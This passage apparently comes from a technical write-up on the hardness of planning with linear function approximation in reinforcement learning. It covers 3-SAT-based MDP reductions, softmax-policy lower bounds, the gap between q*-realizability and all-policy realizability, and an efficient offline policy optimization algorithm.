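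In the paper's hard MDPs, the agent sets n variables to true or false, one at a time. The reward at the end is the fraction of a 3-SAT formula's clauses that the assignment satisfies. There are two actions, and transitions and rewards are deterministic.

The policies in the class are greedy with respect to a second feature map φ′. At stage h, coordinate h of φ′ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and all other coordinates are 0. The sign of coordinate h of the weight vector therefore determines the action, whatever the agent did before. Each policy corresponds to one fixed assignment, and the class covers all 2^n assignments.

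The action-values of all these policies are linear in features that describe what is left of the formula. Once the agent has set some variables, each clause is satisfied, violated, or reduced to a shorter clause about the remaining variables. The features are the number of satisfied clauses and the number of times each possible remaining clause occurs, all divided by the total number of clauses. Since a policy in the class fixes the remaining variables in advance, each remaining clause has a weight of 1 if the policy will satisfy it and 0 otherwise. The number of features grows as n³ in the number of variables n, and is 1,313,601 for 100 variables.

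Finding the best policy in the class means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is the MAX-3SAT problem. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of them on average, so the optimum is at least 7/8. A planner that loses at most 0.05 would achieve more than 94 percent of the optimum. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the optimum unless P = NP. Planning in these MDPs is therefore NP-hard, even with global access. The difficulty is purely computational, because the features of the two actions in the start state list every remaining clause.

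The paper's other theorem concerns softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(⟨φ′(s, a), θ′⟩). In these MDPs, such a policy sets each variable by an independent, possibly biased coin toss. Its values are averages over assignments, and they are linear in the same features. Under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, the paper derives a lower bound on running time that is exponential in d^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, for a small enough constant loss. The proof uses formulas in which each variable occurs in few clauses. Each coin toss therefore changes the reward only slightly, so a single episode of a good policy probably gives a good assignment. The premise of this bound no longer holds either, but this does not affect the NP-hardness result.

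### Between a linear q* and linear values for every policy

The paper describes its condition as lying between q*-realizability and full q^π-realizability, since the class may include an optimal policy. This description is correct if the class contains a policy that is optimal in every state. In the hard MDPs, however, the class is only certain to contain a policy that is optimal from the start state, and q* need not be linear.

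The two clauses "x₁ or x₃" and "x₂ or not x₃" are enough to show this. After the agent has set x₁ and x₂, some value of x₃ satisfies both clauses unless x₁ and x₂ are both false.

| x₁, x₂ | Clauses already satisfied | Remaining clauses | Most clauses the agent can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true | 1 | x₃ | 2 |
| True, false | 1 | not x₃ | 2 |
| False, false | 0 | x₃; not x₃ | 1 |
| True, true | 2 | none | 2 |

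The features of the first two rows have the same sum as those of the last two, so the values of any linear function must also have equal sums. But the optimal values add up to 4 in the first two rows and 3 in the last two. A policy that always makes x₃ true satisfies 2, 1, 1 and 2 clauses in the four rows, so both of its sums are 3.

The theorem shows that full q^π-realizability cannot be weakened to linear values for an exponentially large class of policies, even if that class contains the best policy from the start state. It does not show that planning stays hard when q* is linear and the values of more policies are linear too. If q* were linear in all the hard MDPs, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm for deterministic problems would solve them in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

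Policy iteration fails here because improving a policy can take it outside the class. In the example, an improved policy makes x₃ true in the first row and false in the second, but every policy in the class makes the same choice in both. The improved policy's values need not be linear, so the next fit can be wrong.

The policy features φ′ also differ from the value features φ. Planners based on linear features usually produce policies that are greedy with respect to φ itself, and the paper leaves that case open.

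### Efficient algorithms under stronger assumptions

No paper from 2026 appears to have narrowed the gap between the 2023 bounds and the two exponential-time planners. The polynomial-time algorithms published that year assume more about the features. The algorithms of Ke and colleagues and of Mhammedi and colleagues require deterministic transitions and allow random rewards, and the satisfiability MDPs have both. They avoid the hardness because one assumes that every policy's value function is linear and the other assumes linear Bellman completeness.

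*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, from November 2026, also allows random transitions. Its algorithm learns from recorded episodes of a single unknown policy. Earlier work showed that such data can be sufficient but did not provide an efficient algorithm.

The algorithm makes one backward pass with one regression per stage, and it avoids the growth of errors in least-squares value iteration by choosing targets that are exactly linear. Suppose its predictions in some state are 3 for one action and 7 for the other, each with an error of at most 1. The true values are then at most 4 and at least 6, so some random choice between the two actions has a value of exactly 6. The algorithm replaces the rest of the recorded reward from this state with that value, which it computes as 7 − 1. If the predictions are too close together to guarantee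 such a choice, the actions are nearly equally good, and the algorithm keeps the recorded reward. On average, every target is therefore the action-value of one actual policy, which is linear by assumption. The algorithm never computes that policy.

The running time is polynomial in d, H, the number of actions, the inverse of the target loss and a coverage constant C. The policy that produces the data must visit every part of the state-action space at least 1/C times as often as any other policy would. The trees in the hardness proofs fail this condition too. If a tree has N final states, the policy that produces the data reaches at least one of them with probability at most 1/N. Another policy can always reach that state, so C must be at least N, which is exponential in the horizon.
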